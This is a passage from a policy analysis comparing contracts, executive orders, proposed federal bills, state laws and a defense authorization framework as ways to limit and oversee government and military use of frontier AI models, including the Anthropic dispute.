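Asking the same questions about each legal instrument makes the two cases easier to compare. "Standard clause" here means public wording, such as GSA's, that an agency requires in many agreements.

| | OT agreement | FAR contract | Standard clause | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Those who sign | Those who sign, and some subcontractors | Every supplier whose agreement contains it | Everyone it covers, including companies that sell nothing to the government and, if Congress chooses, the government itself |
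| Who can enforce it? | The parties, though it is uncertain which court would hear them | The parties, through a fixed claims process | The parties to each agreement | Regulators, prosecutors or private people, depending on the wording |
| Who can read it? | Usually the parties and some auditors | Anyone can read the standard clauses, but usually not the negotiated terms | Anyone | Anyone |
| How easily does it change? | As soon as both sides agree | Both sides agree, or the government orders certain changes | The agency rewrites it for future purchases | Congress passes another law |
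| Does it act before harm? | Only if the negotiators require tests or limits first | Inspection comes first, but limits on use need negotiating | Yes, if it requires tests before use | Yes, if it bars release or use until a test or approval |

The limited reach of a contract term matters most when the concern is what an agency does with AI. If one company's OT agreement bars an agency from using a language model to build files on American protesters, the agency can use a competitor's model for the same job. A standard clause would rule out competitors' models too, but only if the government wanted the clause, and it would not cover software that officials wrote themselves. A statute could ban the activity whatever tool the agency used.

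A contract can do more than a statute to prevent accidents. Many laws only require a company to report an accident or pay for it. An OT agreement can keep a model away from users until it passes a test, and the Army can withhold payment in the meantime.

Statutes can also be badly enforced. One of the supply chain laws that Hegseth used against Anthropic required him to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered. His letters left this out and the committees did not ask about it, leaving Anthropic to challenge the designation in court. Secrecy can also keep people from challenging surveillance in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government was intercepting their communications, or certainly would.

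A law that limits the government's use of AI therefore needs an enforcer with access to the facts. In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells discusses a dedicated authority to oversee AI in the public sector, as well as preventive measures, because a single system can harm so many people. Such an authority would not have to rely on suppliers being willing to object or on government buyers limiting their own use of AI.

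A law's permanence can also be a drawback. A law that covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation will miss dangerous ones as developers learn to build equally capable models with less. An OT agreement can instead name the model it covers.

### The June 2026 executive order

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, the congressional newspaper Roll Call reported. Companies can give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, argues that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but results in licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced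 models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited a release at the government's request.

The order covers models whether or not an agency buys them, and the government can check them for dangers before the public gets access. An OT agreement could secure early access to a supplier's new models, but it would have no effect on a company that did not sign one.

On other questions, the order does little better than an OT agreement. Companies take part voluntarily, and the public can see little of the arrangement. In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not release details. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups argued in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory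 independent audits.

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline. An OT agreement could also give the Army the right to read the auditors' reports on any model it uses, and require the supplier to fix faults that affect military work.

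### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how strictly they would control a release:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Independent organizations would do the testing.
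- **The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. It too relies on independent organizations for testing.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and evaluators would test them before the company used them internally or released them.

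Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a set level of human oversight over AI development. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violations would bring civil penalties.

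An OT agreement could do very little of what AI regulation does. It normally gives no rights to third parties whom the model harms. A buyer's right to test usually covers the product it is buying, not an unreleased model that the developer uses in its own research. A supplier might promise a customer that it will slow its research, but that promise would not bind its competitors.

The proposals concentrate on very large harms, which is one reason they leave gaps that contracts can fill. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in the version its sponsors published in July, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A fuel plan that left a convoy stranded would probably fall outside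 the definition, however many soldiers were at risk. Only the Army's agreement would be likely to set a limit on fuel errors.

Coverage also depends on size. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July text, explains that basic reporting duties would apply to any developer that trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a co-sponsor of that version, presented these limits as a way to spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. Many of the startups that OT agreements are supposed to attract would therefore owe the government only what their agreements required.

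The SAFE AI Act would also be slow to take effect. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress enacted it on 1 July 2027, most of its rules would begin on 1 January 2029, just before a two-year OT agreement signed in early January 2027 ended. Passage is far from certain, because the bill has only one Republican backer. Bills that this Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

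All three proposals, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, regulate the companies that develop AI. They would make Claude or ChatGPT safer in some respects, but they would not decide whether the military may use either one to study Americans' data, which was the subject of the Anthropic dispute.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and developers must report serious safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

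Unlike a typical OT agreement, these laws apply to a developer whether or not the government is its customer, and they produce documents that anyone can read. An agreements officer can start from a supplier's published framework and turn the parts that matter to the Army into contractual promises.

A state has little power over federal purchases, though, and generally cannot regulate how a federal agency uses a product. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer. Whether an OT agreement counts as such a contract is debatable, but an agreement that forbade a supplier to disclose incidents on a military network could put the supplier's state reporting duty in doubt. The parties could avoid this by agreeing that their terms do not prevent any report that state law requires, except for classified details.

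Federal proposals have left more room for state laws over the year. A draft that Trahan and Obernolte released in June would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their July bill narrowed the block to three functions. None of the three proposals under consideration in December would override stronger state laws, and Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

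### The defense authorization bill

Unlike the three frontier AI bills, the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 could directly limit the military's use of AI. The version the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The framework would turn the department's policy of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so a defense secretary could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting a directive.

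The framework also explains what human judgment requires. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The department would have to run a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. AI could not make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

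The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its text omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, and it is less specific on domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. The Pentagon's operational testing office would be responsible for testing, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

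In early December it was uncertain whether any of this would become law, because congressional leaders had not yet released their compromise text. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

A statute like this would set the limits that Anthropic tried and failed to set by contract. It would bind the department no matter which company supplied the model, and neither a negotiator nor a defense secretary could bargain the limits away. Suppliers would also no longer have to risk exclusion by insisting on a limit alone.

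The department would still need good contract terms to comply, because the duties would fall on the department, not its suppliers. It cannot keep records of target selection if the supplier's model does not produce them, or add faults to an incident repository if the supplier never reports them. An OT agreement would have to require the supplier to build in the shutdown control, deliver the logs in a usable format, and report near misses by a deadline.
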